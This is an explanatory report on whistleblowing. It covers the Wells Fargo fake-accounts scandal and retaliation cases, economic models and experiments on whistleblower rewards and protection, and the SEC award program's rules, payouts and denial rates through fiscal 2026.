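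On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the City Attorney. The settlements disclosed that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees between January 2011 and March 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, they also put the number of possibly unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million. About 1.5 million of these were deposit accounts, which consultants identified from patterns in account data from May 2011 to July 2015, so some may have been genuine. In August 2017 the bank raised the total to about 3.5 million after extending the review to January 2009 through September 2016.

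The directors wrote that the board first learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements, but the OCC's reviewers found that it had received regular reports since 2005 showing sales violations as the largest category of internal EthicsLine cases. Both accounts can be true, since the hotline data was in quarterly audit committee packages of up to 150 pages, and nobody marked sales practices as a major risk until 2014. But the reports make it harder to blame only the managers who withheld information. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that the directors' investigation had failed to reach the root causes of the scandal. The directors conceded that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal.

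In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases with the Justice Department and the SEC. Prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges for three years. The bank admitted that its sales goals had led thousands of employees to open millions of accounts under false pretenses or without consent, according to Business Insurance's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe*. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that by March 2026 the scandal had cost more than $5 billion in penalties, settlements and redress.

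The Federal Reserve imposed a more unusual penalty in 2018, when it barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve announced the end of this cap on June 3, 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Stumpf resigned in October 2016 after hostile hearings in Congress. He gave up about $41 million in unvested shares, the bank took back another $28 million, and he later paid the OCC $17.5 million. Tolstedt lost shares and options worth about $66 million. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, the only criminal charge against an executive in the affair, and received probation with a period of home confinement.

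Other executives fared much better by contesting their cases. In 2025 the OCC settled with two former audit executives for a combined $150,000, after ordering them to pay $8.5 million. It dropped a $10 million penalty and an industry ban against Russ Anderson, who denied its charges and was appealing in federal court. The OCC says that all its cases were justified and that it collected more than $43 million in total.

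### Employees who reported misconduct

The evidence of retaliation is much less complete than that of fake accounts. The strongest evidence of retaliation is three OSHA orders, which the agency issued after investigating but before any judge had heard the cases.

| Employee | Lost job | OSHA order | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank manager, Los Angeles area | 2010 | April 2017 | About $5.4 million | Bank said it would appeal; outcome unclear |
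| Branch manager, Pomona, California | September 2011 | July 2017 | $577,500 | Bank appealed; confidential settlement in January 2018 |
| Senior commercial banking manager, Chicago area | 2019 | September 2022 | More than $22 million | Bank said it would appeal; outcome unclear |

The Pomona case is the one most clearly about fake accounts. Claudia Ponce de Leon reported that at least three bankers under her were opening accounts for customers or enrolling them in products without their knowledge or consent. OSHA found that her reports contributed to her dismissal, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower* (2017). The bank said it fired her because colleagues repeatedly complained about how she treated them, and that OSHA had not interviewed witnesses who could confirm this. Her lawyer replied that big companies always portray whistleblowers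 as bad employees and that Ponce de Leon's record was very good.

The two sides settled on January 12, 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo, Ending Appeal, Settles Whistleblower's Retaliation Case* (2018), so no hearing will test their accounts of what happened. OSHA had ordered the bank to reinstate the whistleblower, and an appeal does not suspend such an order. But in December 2017, five months after the order, the bank was still arguing that she should have a full hearing before any final decision on reinstatement.

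The Los Angeles manager had told superiors and the hotline about suspected fraud by two bankers he supervised. The bank gave him 90 days to find another position there and dismissed him when he could not. He had still not found work in banking about seven years later, when the U.S. Department of Labor published *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings* (2017). His case was reportedly unrelated to the fake accounts, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *Wells Fargo to Fight OSHA Order to Pay and Reinstate Whistleblower* (2017).

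The largest order, for more than $22 million, concerned conduct other than the fake accounts. The Chicago manager had complained of instructions to falsify customer information and of price fixing (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M*). The bank first gave no reason for the dismissal and later called it part of a restructuring, but investigators found that it had treated other managers in the restructuring differently. The bank objected that OSHA had held no evidentiary hearing and said it had "zero tolerance" for retaliation (*DOL Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $22M for Retaliation Against Whistleblower*, 2022).

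Other former Wells Fargo employees said in 2016 that the bank had put misleading reasons for their departure on their Form U5s after they resisted sales pressure or reported colleagues. A firm must file this form with the industry's self-regulator when someone registered to sell securities leaves, and must state the reason. Other firms check the form before hiring, so a damaging entry can end a career. Three US senators asked the bank to explain the allegations. Many of the people the bank fired really had opened false accounts, so an entry recording misconduct does not prove retaliation. To determine whether the bank retaliated, someone would have to compare each entry with the employee's file and the date of any complaint.

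The directors' lawyers reported finding no pattern of retaliation by April 2017, but their search was limited and unfinished. They approached 11 former employees, and three agreed to talk. The bank's outside employment lawyers reviewed the files of 885 people and found eight cases of concern, which the directors' lawyers were still checking. Most of the 885 had given their names to the EthicsLine and faced disciplinary action within a year. The directors' lawyers were also looking for deliberate retaliation, a stricter standard than OSHA's, which requires an employee to show only that reporting contributed to the punishment. This review and three OSHA orders are not enough to establish how common retaliation was.

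Bacon, the head of investigations, left in 2014 when a reorganization eliminated his post. He took his evidence to the authorities after the scandal broke in 2016. The SEC proposed an award of $179.5 million in July 2024 and cut it to $54.5 million in May 2025, according to American Banker's *SEC slashed offer to Wells Fargo whistleblower by $125M*. The SEC credited him with showing early on that senior management had known, but criticized him for not coming forward until he had left the bank, while investors were still being harmed. His lawyer says the SEC had wanted people to go to their employers first. Bacon is challenging the reduction in federal court.

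## What economic theory and experiments predict about rewards and protection

Michael Bacon went to the authorities only once Wells Fargo could no longer fire him. His timing fits the simplest economic model of whistleblowing, in which an employee compares what she might gain by reporting with what she might lose. She reports if

(chance of an award × value of the award) + moral motive > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

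A potential whistleblower's moral motive is the most money she would give up to stop the wrongdoing or to have a clear conscience. Nobody can observe it directly, and much of the research is about whether offering money changes it.

### What an award is worth in advance

Suppose Dana, the accountant whose bank records bad loans as sound, goes to the SEC, which collects $20 million because of her tip and awards her 20 percent of it, or $4 million. Her lawyer takes a third. If the rest arrives six years after her report, and she discounts future money at 5 percent a year, the award is worth about $2 million to her today:

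$20 million × 0.20 × 2/3 ÷ 1.05⁶ ≈ $2 million

These figures and the ones that follow are assumptions. If Dana has little more than a suspicion, her chance of an award might be 2 percent, for an expected award of about $40,000. If she has documents that prove her managers knew, the chance might be 15 percent and the expected award about $300,000. Either way, she runs a 50 percent risk of retaliation that would cost her $400,000 in lost pay, an expected loss of $200,000. On money alone, reporting pays only if she has the documents. To report on a suspicion, she would need a moral motive worth at least $160,000 to her.

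Dana breaks even at a 10 percent chance of an award. Either doubling the award or halving the risk of retaliation would cut that to 5 percent. Doubling the award adds only $40,000 to the expected payoff for an employee with a suspicion, but $300,000 for one with documents. Halving the risk saves either of them $100,000. Larger awards therefore do more to attract people with strong evidence, while protection matters more to people who are unsure what they have seen.

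This calculation overstates the award's value to her, because few people value a small chance of millions as highly as its average payout. If Dana's total wealth is $600,000, and halving it would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her, she would need a 28 percent chance of an award to break even. Her documents would no longer give her a high enough chance.

### False reports and threats

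A dishonest employee can do the same calculation. An invented story with a 1 percent chance of earning Dana's $2 million is worth $20,000, and its value rises in proportion to the award. The regulator can punish people who lie to it, but unless courts are accurate, this also discourages some true reports, because an honest employee whom a court wrongly disbelieves would suffer the same punishment. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) modeled this tradeoff in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. They concluded that severe retaliation calls for both larger rewards and tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports, and that award programs are not viable where courts are imprecise or the sanctions for lying are mild.

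Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, found that the reward should rise with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose, but only over part of the range. One explanation is that a reward large enough to tempt someone with a great deal to lose would also tempt many liars, and at some point the regulator does better to rely on its own investigators. Givati found that paying whistleblowers is better than employing investigators when the risk of a false report is small.

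Givati also argued, in *Of snitches and riches* (2018), that the regulator may need to offer larger rewards when false reports are more likely to succeed. An employer who risks punishment even when innocent has less reason to obey the law. To restore that incentive, the regulator has to catch more of the guilty, and larger rewards are one way to do that. Givati criticized the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service for setting awards under rules that ignore considerations like this.

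Heyes and Kapur (2009) concluded in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* that the best way for a regulator to handle tips and set penalties also depends on why people report. They compared several motives, including a troubled conscience, concern for society and a grudge against the employer. An employee with a grudge might be keener to report if the fine would ruin the firm, while one who cares about the public might hesitate to destroy a firm that employs thousands of people. Heyes and Kapur found that the best policy generally involves neither the heaviest possible penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

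Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, reached a similar conclusion about pursuing complaints, for a different reason. A manager can threaten to punish an employee if investigators ever arrive. If the regulator acts only on tips, an investigation proves that someone reported, so the manager can limit punishment to those cases. The regulator can weaken the threat by sometimes investigating without a tip and sometimes not acting on one.

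Suppose Dana is the only person who could have reported the bank, and her manager thinks there is a 25 percent chance that she did. If the regulator inspects only after a tip, an inspection makes the manager certain that Dana reported it. If the regulator inspects 60 percent of the banks it has had tips about and 30 percent of the others, an inspection raises the manager's suspicion only to 40 percent. Rates of 10 percent and 5 percent would have the same effect, because only the ratio matters. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise getting people to complain first, and then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. The major drawback is that the regulator has to inspect banks nobody has complained about and ignore many real warnings.

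The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki argued in *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that the threat of a report to a regulator deters corporate crime, but that an excessive reward can lead employees to skip internal reporting. In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025), he nevertheless rejected the common claim that rewards considerably discourage internal reports, arguing that concern for others is a crucial reason people report both to their company and to regulators.

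Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan modeled a manager who discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager tells nobody, and reporting falls because the workers have nothing to report. In the McCombs School of Business article *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, Zheng points to Theranos, whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty blood-testing devices. The example shows that secrecy does damage, but it doesn't show that rewards cause secrecy. The argument also applies only where managers don't need to tell their staff. Barclays' managers, for example, could not lower the bank's LIBOR figures without telling the submitters.

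### Do rewards displace moral motives?

The example so far assumes that an award leaves the moral motive unchanged, which many psychologists and economists doubt. Someone who would report out of duty may feel less dutiful once money is on offer, an effect called crowding out. Suppose Dana's moral motive is worth $210,000, slightly more than her expected loss, so that she would report unpaid. If the prospect of an award reduces that motive by a third, to $140,000, a 2 percent chance of the award raises the total to only $180,000, and she stays silent. With a 15 percent chance, the total is $440,000 and she reports. Crowding out is therefore mainly an argument against small or unlikely rewards.

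*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) looked for this effect in a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees. Each participant read a scenario in which an employer commits fraud, and said what they would do. The researchers varied the law, which could offer a high or low reward, protect people who report, impose a duty to report or fine people for staying silent. They found that in some cases a reward led to less reporting. A later experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, also found that incentives can discourage reporting in certain contexts.

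In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) describe the differences that Feldman and Lobel found between legal regimes as rather small. Employees with a strong internal motive to report gave much the same answer whatever the law, while those with a weak one were most willing to report when the reward or the fine was high. Participants also expected to behave better than other people would, which is a reason to distrust their answers. Earlier research had found that people's stated intention to report is only weakly related to whether they do.

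Schmolke and Utikal therefore ran an experiment with real money. They put 505 participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, each worth 5 euro cents. One member could switch to a division that raised his own total and one other person's to 120, cut a third person's to 60 and left the other two at 100. Three of the others learned of his choice. The fifth member did not, but could take points from him if someone reported it. Reporting cost 6 points. The table shows the percentage willing to report.

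| | Gained from the misconduct | Unaffected | Lost from it | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12 | 18 | 71 | 33 |
| Duty to report, no penalty | 47 | 41 | 76 | 55 |
| Reward of 10 points | 44 | 88 | 100 | 77 |
| Reward of 50 points | 78 | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87 | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94 | 89 | 100 | 94 |

A reward of 10 points left the whistleblower 20 cents better off and more than doubled reporting, so the results show no sign that small rewards do harm. The size of the reward mattered mainly to people who had gained from the misconduct, the group most like Barclays' traders. Each figure is based on only 15 to 18 people, however, so the modest gaps in the table mean little. Fines for staying silent worked even better than rewards, but a regulator can't fine witnesses it doesn't know about. Schmolke and Utikal accept that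 this probably makes rewards the better tool.

A second experiment, with 364 participants and no rewards, varied who received the report. Among victims of the misconduct, 76 percent were willing to report it when the recipient had also lost from it, compared with 44 percent when the recipient was unaffected and 41 percent when the recipient had profited. Victims had reason not to report to recipients who had profited, because those recipients took an average of only 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 62 for unaffected ones. Part of the moral motive, then, is the expectation that a report will achieve something, which an employee may reasonably doubt if her employer is making money from the fraud.

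In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment that more closely resembled a workplace, with 471 participants playing managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the law to double a fund that the firm shared, but this cost each of six members of the public 2 points. An employee who reported the manager paid 5 points ($2.50) and, in about half the sessions, received a 10-point reward. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about its losses and whether it could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

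When the public did not know about its losses, the reward raised reporting from 19 to 59 percent without the faces and from 9 to 40 percent with them. When the public knew, the reward raised reporting from 18 to 57 percent with the faces but made little difference without them (23 percent unpaid, 21 percent paid). Butler and colleagues had expected payment to make public approval less appealing, but it did not. They suggest that the reward may have displaced a moral motive in the one condition where it failed, but the experiment was not designed to test this, and the paid and unpaid versions of that condition had only 46 decisions combined. Accounting fraud reported confidentially to the SEC probably most resembles the condition with hidden losses and no faces, where the reward roughly tripled reporting.

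### Protection and false claims

Protection can attract false reports even without a financial reward. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this with 600 participants, nearly all of them students, in six versions of a game. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could gain by harming a third party, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could pay to investigate. On average, half of the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so the employer wanted to fire them. A protected employee kept the job whatever happened.

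| | No protection | Protection after any report | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports, less productive employees | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| True reports, more productive employees | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| False reports, less productive employees | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False reports, more productive employees | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
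| Misconduct, employers of less productive employees | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Misconduct, employers of more productive employees | 42% | 56% | 46% |

The first two rows give the share of employees who reported when the employer had misbehaved, and the next two the share who reported when the employer had not. Protection after any report produced more true reports, but so many false ones that prosecutors began to ignore them. Without protection, an employer with a less productive employee faced about a 71 percent chance that misconduct would lead to a report and an investigation (0.76 × 0.93 from the table). With protection after any report, the chance was about 63 percent, which helps explain why misconduct did not fall.

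In an experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting only whistleblowers whose reports were confirmed removed most of the false reports and kept most of the true ones. The researchers do not recommend this rule as a policy, because real employees would have to wait years for a court to confirm their reports. The rule also depends on competent investigators. Employers misbehaved more often in a version of the experiment where investigations missed 30 percent of misconduct.

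The experiment probably exaggerates the problem of false claims under American law. In the game, a false report carried no penalty and gave the employee complete job security. Section 806 covers only reports that the employee reasonably believes, and a bank can still dismiss a poor performer if it can show that the report was not the reason. The more general lesson, that extra reports are of little use if they make investigators less willing to act, is harder to reject.

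### Deterrence and the loss of a career

These experiments mostly show that rewards and protection make people more willing to report. The evidence that they deter wrongdoing is much weaker. In Schmolke and Utikal's first experiment, 6 percent of the people who could misbehave did so when there was no incentive to report them, compared with 33 percent when the reward was 50 points. Each condition had only 17 or 18 such people, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is not evidence of deterrence. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, only about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law. Managers did so less often when whistleblowers could earn a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

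The effect of rewards is harder to predict when the informant is also one of the offenders. Schmolke and Utikal describe two experiments on price-fixing cartels with such informants. In one, a single-round game, paying informants out of the other members' fines led to many cartels and high prices. In the other, a repeated game, rewards led to very high reporting rates and lower prices. Field studies are needed to determine whether award programs deter real fraud.

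Deciding to report is also much easier in the laboratory than in real life. Schmolke and Utikal, like Butler and colleagues, set rewards that exceeded the cost of reporting and paid them with certainty on the same day. Dana, who has only a suspicion, has to weigh an expected reward of $40,000 against an expected loss of $200,000. The conditions without rewards are a better guide to her choice. In those conditions, a third of Schmolke and Utikal's participants and about a sixth of Butler and colleagues' employees reported even though they lost money by doing so, but the losses were only 30 euro cents and $2.50, respectively. In the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, an employee who was fired lost less than €3 and began the next round with a clean record.

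The participants usually made their choices before they knew whether any misconduct had happened, so they chose without the fear and anger of discovering it. Butler and colleagues cite a review of dozens of studies, which found that effects observed with this method also appear when people respond to real events. That supports the method, but it does not show that people would choose the same way with real-life stakes.

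Money seems to influence people who risk their careers by reporting. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that whistleblowers filed more False Claims Act lawsuits after court decisions increased their financial incentives. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the harm of retaliation, which may extend well beyond one job. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, model employers who avoid hiring people they think are likely to report them. De Mot and Mungan acknowledge that evidence of this is hard to find because managers who do it have strong reasons to hide it.

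The Wells Fargo manager from Los Angeles was still out of banking about seven years after he was fired. If retaliation would cost Dana $1.5 million over the rest of her career instead of $400,000, she would need a 38 percent chance of an award to break even, but with her documents she has a 15 percent chance.

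## The SEC award program: rules and results since 2011

A whistleblower's chance of an award depends first on whether the SEC acts on the tip. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, first took his suspicions about Bernard Madoff to the SEC in 2000. His 2005 memorandum, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, offered two explanations for Madoff's steady profits. Madoff might be trading illegally ahead of his customers' orders, in which case Markopolos thought the SEC could pay him a reward. Markopolos thought it much more likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. There was no reward for reporting that, and Markopolos wrote that he was doing so because it was the right thing to do. SEC staff opened an investigation and closed it without finding the fraud, which came to light only when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

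### The old bounty scheme

Markopolos had read the law correctly. Congress had let the SEC pay informants since 1988, but only for tips about insider trading. A payment could not exceed 10 percent of the civil penalty, and the SEC could refuse to pay without any court reviewing its decision. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC’s Bounty Program* (2010), which grew out of the inquiry into Madoff, found that the agency had paid $159,537 to five people in more than 20 years. The SEC filed 241 insider trading cases between FY2005 and FY2009 and approved four payments.

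Hardly anyone knew that the scheme existed. It had no application form, and some of the staff who received applications told the reviewers they knew nothing about it. Many applications were vague, but a senior official dismissed one without asking the sender for more information. Another applicant had further evidence that nobody requested. The SEC never made a formal decision on about 30 applications it received between 2005 and the start of 2010, and it did not tell those applicants what had happened to their applications. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, told Congress in 2009 that a whistleblower's main reward was "the good feeling you get of having done something important".

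The program that replaced the bounties in 2011 covers any violation of securities law, requires the SEC to pay informants who qualify, and lets them appeal if it refuses. Outsiders can also qualify, and an analysis of public data counts as original information if it reveals something not generally known. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), about 38 percent of that year's recipients were outsiders, such as investors and competitors. But only 10 of the year's 47 awards relied even partly on the informant's own analysis.

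Markopolos would probably have received nothing for his warnings under the new rules. The SEC pays only for information that leads to a successful case, and it denies claims when its enforcement staff did not use the tip. He was already reporting without a reward, so offering him one would not have changed what he did. The SEC needed a better way to evaluate tips at least as much as it needed money to attract them.

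### From tip to payment

Dana can send her tip through the SEC's website. If she wants to stay anonymous, her lawyer checks her identity, keeps her signed form and files the tip for her. The tip goes to the Office of Market Intelligence, a team of lawyers, accountants and market specialists that is separate from the office running the award program. The SEC received 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in FY2024, according to its enforcement results.

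If the tip looks promising, enforcement staff may open an investigation, or examiners may inspect the bank. Of the 47 people who received awards in FY2024, 27 had prompted a new investigation or examination. The other 20 had contributed significantly to an investigation already open.

If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, it becomes a covered action, and the SEC posts a notice on its website. Dana then has 90 days to apply, so she or her lawyer has to watch for the notice. According to the SEC's *Claim an Award* page, the notice does not mean that a tip played any part in the case.

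Lawyers in the whistleblower office ask the investigators for written statements about what Dana contributed. The office's lawyers then recommend an award or a denial, and two other groups of SEC lawyers review the recommendation. A panel called the Claims Review Staff then sends her a preliminary determination, which includes the proposed percentage if she is to receive an award. She can ask the panel to reconsider. In FY2024 the office received 396 award applications and 49 requests for reconsideration.

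The panel next sends a proposed decision to the SEC's commissioners. If no commissioner asks for a review within 30 days, the proposal becomes the final order. Plainly weak claims go through a shorter process, and the whistleblower office issues the preliminary denial itself.

Dana has 30 days to appeal a denial to a federal appeals court. Under the U.S. Code, whistleblowers cannot appeal the size of an award that falls between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. This may be an obstacle for Michael Bacon, the former Wells Fargo investigator who is challenging the cut to his award.

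### How the SEC sets the percentage

Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that an informant should receive the maximum award of 30 percent when it does not expect that award to exceed $5 million. The presumption applies only if the informant did not take part in the misconduct, unreasonably delay reporting it or interfere with the company's own reporting system. The SEC can still pay less if the informant gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. In FY2024 it applied the presumption in about 90 percent of cases small enough to qualify. The CFTC has adopted the presumption too.

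Suppose an informant exposes a fund manager who has already spent much of his investors' money. The SEC orders the manager to pay $12 million. Thirty percent of that is $3.6 million, which is below the limit, so the presumption applies. When the SEC issues its final order it has collected $4 million. A year later it collects another $2 million from the sale of the manager's house, and the remaining $6 million never arrives. The informant receives

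0.30 × $4 million + 0.30 × $2 million = $1.8 million

This is half of what one might have expected from the sanctions. Unlike the award, the $1 million threshold for a covered action is based on the money ordered.

The $5 million limit also means that a larger case can produce a smaller award. An informant whose tip brings in $16 million can normally expect the full 30 percent, or $4.8 million. If the tip brings in $20 million, the maximum award would be $6 million, so the presumption no longer applies. At 20 percent, the rate in Dana's example, the informant would receive $4 million, which is $800,000 less than in the smaller case.

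Above the limit, the SEC weighs the significance of the information, how much the informant helped, whether she used her company's reporting system, and how much the case mattered to law enforcement. This last factor may count for more when the fraud is ongoing or took place partly abroad, where SEC staff have trouble gathering evidence. The SEC may not lower the percentage just because the award would be large.

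When informants share an award, the timing and significance of their contributions can greatly affect how much each receives. In August 2024 two people shared about $98 million. The one who prompted the investigations and kept helping received about $82 million. The other, who came forward later and contributed to one aspect of the case, received about $16 million.

Someone who reports too late can lose much more than priority over other informants, as Bacon's case shows. The SEC reduced three awards for delay in FY2024 and eight in FY2025. It also reduced three awards in FY2024 and four in FY2025 because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced none in either year for interfering with a company's reporting system.

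### How many people send tips

The SEC received fewer than about 6,000 whistleblower tips in each fiscal year from 2012 to 2019, according to an article on JD Supra. The number had roughly doubled by FY2021, and Phillips & Cohen's *SEC’s Office of the Whistleblower Has Record-Setting Year* put the FY2023 total at almost 50 percent above the previous record. But two people sent a large share of the tips from that year on.

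| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | unknown | unknown |
| 2022 | 12,322 | unknown | unknown |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The total rose by 6,032 in FY2023, less than the number of tips the two people sent. Everyone else therefore sent fewer tips than the year before, unless the two had already been sending many then. The JD Supra article interpreted the increase as a sign that people knew about the program and were comfortable using it, which was reasonable because the SEC didn't disclose the two people's share until a year later. Arnold & Porter (2024) then questioned whether FY2024 was a record. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in FY2025.

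The two people's tips probably distort other figures as well. Market manipulation made up 37 percent of the allegations in FY2024, when the SEC included their tips in the breakdown, and 28 percent in FY2025. In FY2024, more tips came from South Carolina, which is not a major financial center, than from New York, though the SEC does not say whether either person lives in South Carolina.

About 1 percent of tips earn an award, if awards typically come about six years after the tip. On that assumption, the 48 awards in FY2025 and 65 in FY2026 came from years with roughly 6,000 or 7,000 tips. The estimate is rough because some people send several tips and others share an award. It is lower than the 2 percent chance in the example where Dana has little more than a suspicion, but many tips come from people who know much less than she does.

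### A few very large awards

According to Smoak, the SEC counted 65 awards to individuals in its FY2026 report, issued on November 16, 2026. The first row of the table below is the SEC's running total through the end of FY2024 (more than $2.2 billion to 444 people) minus the figures for the two years that follow in the table.

| Fiscal year | Awards to individuals | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
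| 2011 to 2022 | about 330 | about $1.35 billion | $4.1 million |
| 2023 | 68 | nearly $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The SEC has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.4 billion. When it counts recipients, it includes each person who shares an award and counts a person twice if they receive awards in two final orders.

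One informant received $279 million in FY2023, nearly half of that year's total. The other 67 averaged about $4.8 million, close to the average for earlier years. The large award made the total a record even though the number of recipients fell to 68, from more than 100 in each of the two previous years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023). In FY2024, three awards of about $98 million, $37 million and $28 million made up almost two thirds of the total.

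Partway through FY2026, the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people, according to Whistleblower Network News, a publication that favors award programs. Three of them received $77 million in total, while fourteen received less than $500,000 each. The publication described the average award as a historic low, but its figures give an average of about $3.5 million, well above the FY2025 average. The median award was under $500,000, however, and that is a more useful figure than the average for an employee deciding whether to risk her career.

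Supporters often measure the program by the sanctions in cases that used whistleblowers' information. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC received record number of whistleblower tips in 2023 fiscal year* puts these at more than $6.3 billion, compared with $1.5 billion in awards. That total may include sanctions the SEC would have obtained without whistleblowers. In FY2024, for example, 20 of the 47 award recipients helped with investigations that the SEC had already opened.

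### Lower sanctions and later awards

Because awards lag behind cases, the rise in FY2026 is a poor predictor of future awards. The sanctions the SEC obtained that year are a better predictor, and they were low at $1.095 billion. A court in a separate case had deemed $235 million of that already satisfied.

That leaves $860 million. Even if every case had started with a tip and the SEC collected every dollar, awards could not exceed 30 percent of that, or $258 million. At that maximum rate, matching the $158 million awarded in FY2026 would require collecting about $527 million from whistleblowers' cases, or 61 percent of the $860 million. Awards based on related cases by other authorities could raise the total. For example, Foley & Lardner's *SEC Enforcement Stats for FY 2023* quotes a Law360 report that the $279 million award went to someone who helped the US government obtain about $1 billion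 from the telecoms company Ericsson over foreign bribery.

The decline is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Orders for FY2025 totaled $17.9 billion, but the SEC (2026) noted that this included some repaid profits that were also counted as already satisfied. The FY2023 figure of roughly $5 billion is probably a fairer baseline. The same calculation for that year gives a ceiling of $1.5 billion, almost six times as high.

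Some of the lost sanctions may never have produced many awards. The SEC's current leadership has criticized its predecessors for imposing $2.3 billion in penalties since FY2022 on firms that failed to keep records of employees' messages, saying the cases identified no direct harm to investors. The SEC brought 95 of these cases for much the same failing, so it probably relied less on insiders than it does in a complicated accounting fraud. The agency now says it wants to concentrate on fraud, which could make informants more useful. But fraudsters have often spent the money by the time the SEC catches them, leaving less to collect.

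Sanctions could also recover. The SEC says that fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's leaders regard the past year as a starting point and want the enforcement staff to do more. If sanctions don't recover, awards will probably fall again in a few years.

The size of the Investor Protection Fund is unlikely to limit awards. The fund held $318.5 million at the end of FY2025, about twice what the SEC awarded the following year. It paid out $170 million in FY2025, when new awards totaled $60 million, because the SEC was still paying awards from earlier years. The fund earned $16 million in interest that year but received no significant new money from sanctions. Under the U.S. Code, money from sanctions generally isn't added to the fund while its balance is above $300 million.

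### Delay and denials

By 2023, the Los Angeles Times was describing a program under strain, with more tips and no growth in staff or budget. The SEC's later disclosure about the two people makes the rise in tips weaker evidence of strain, although staff still have to sort the tips they send. The staffing problem became more serious when the SEC as a whole lost 17 percent of its staff in FY2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). At the end of FY2024, the whistleblower office had 18 attorneys besides its managers.

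The SEC replies that frivolous claims delay the good ones and that it has made its reviews more efficient. Both may be true, but its annual reports for FY2024 and FY2025 give no average waiting time for a decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the wait is getting shorter. The reports give the number of awards the SEC reduced because the informant was slow to report. According to the FY2024 report, callers to the office's hotline typically hear back within three business days.

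The SEC denies far more claims than it grants. In FY2025 it denied claims by 275 people and made awards to 48, so about 15 percent of those who received a final decision succeeded. In the first quarter of FY2026 it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It made its next award on February 26, 2026, almost five months after the previous one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026*.

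Anyone can claim an award in any covered action with little effort, so a low success rate is not evidence of unfairness. In FY2025, the SEC permanently barred five people who had each filed at least three frivolous claims. It also issued 198 preliminary denials that year through the shorter route. Among claims that went through the full review, it issued 82 preliminary determinations in favor of an award and 114 against, so about 42 percent succeeded at that stage. This rate is a fairer measure of an informed claimant's chances, though it depends on the SEC's judgment of which claims are plainly weak.

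The 82 favorable determinations also suggested that more awards were coming. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, saw reason for "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Outten & Golden found that by the middle of 2026 the SEC had issued more awards than in all of calendar 2025, though without the very large ones of earlier years. Smoak still thinks the agency has become stingier.

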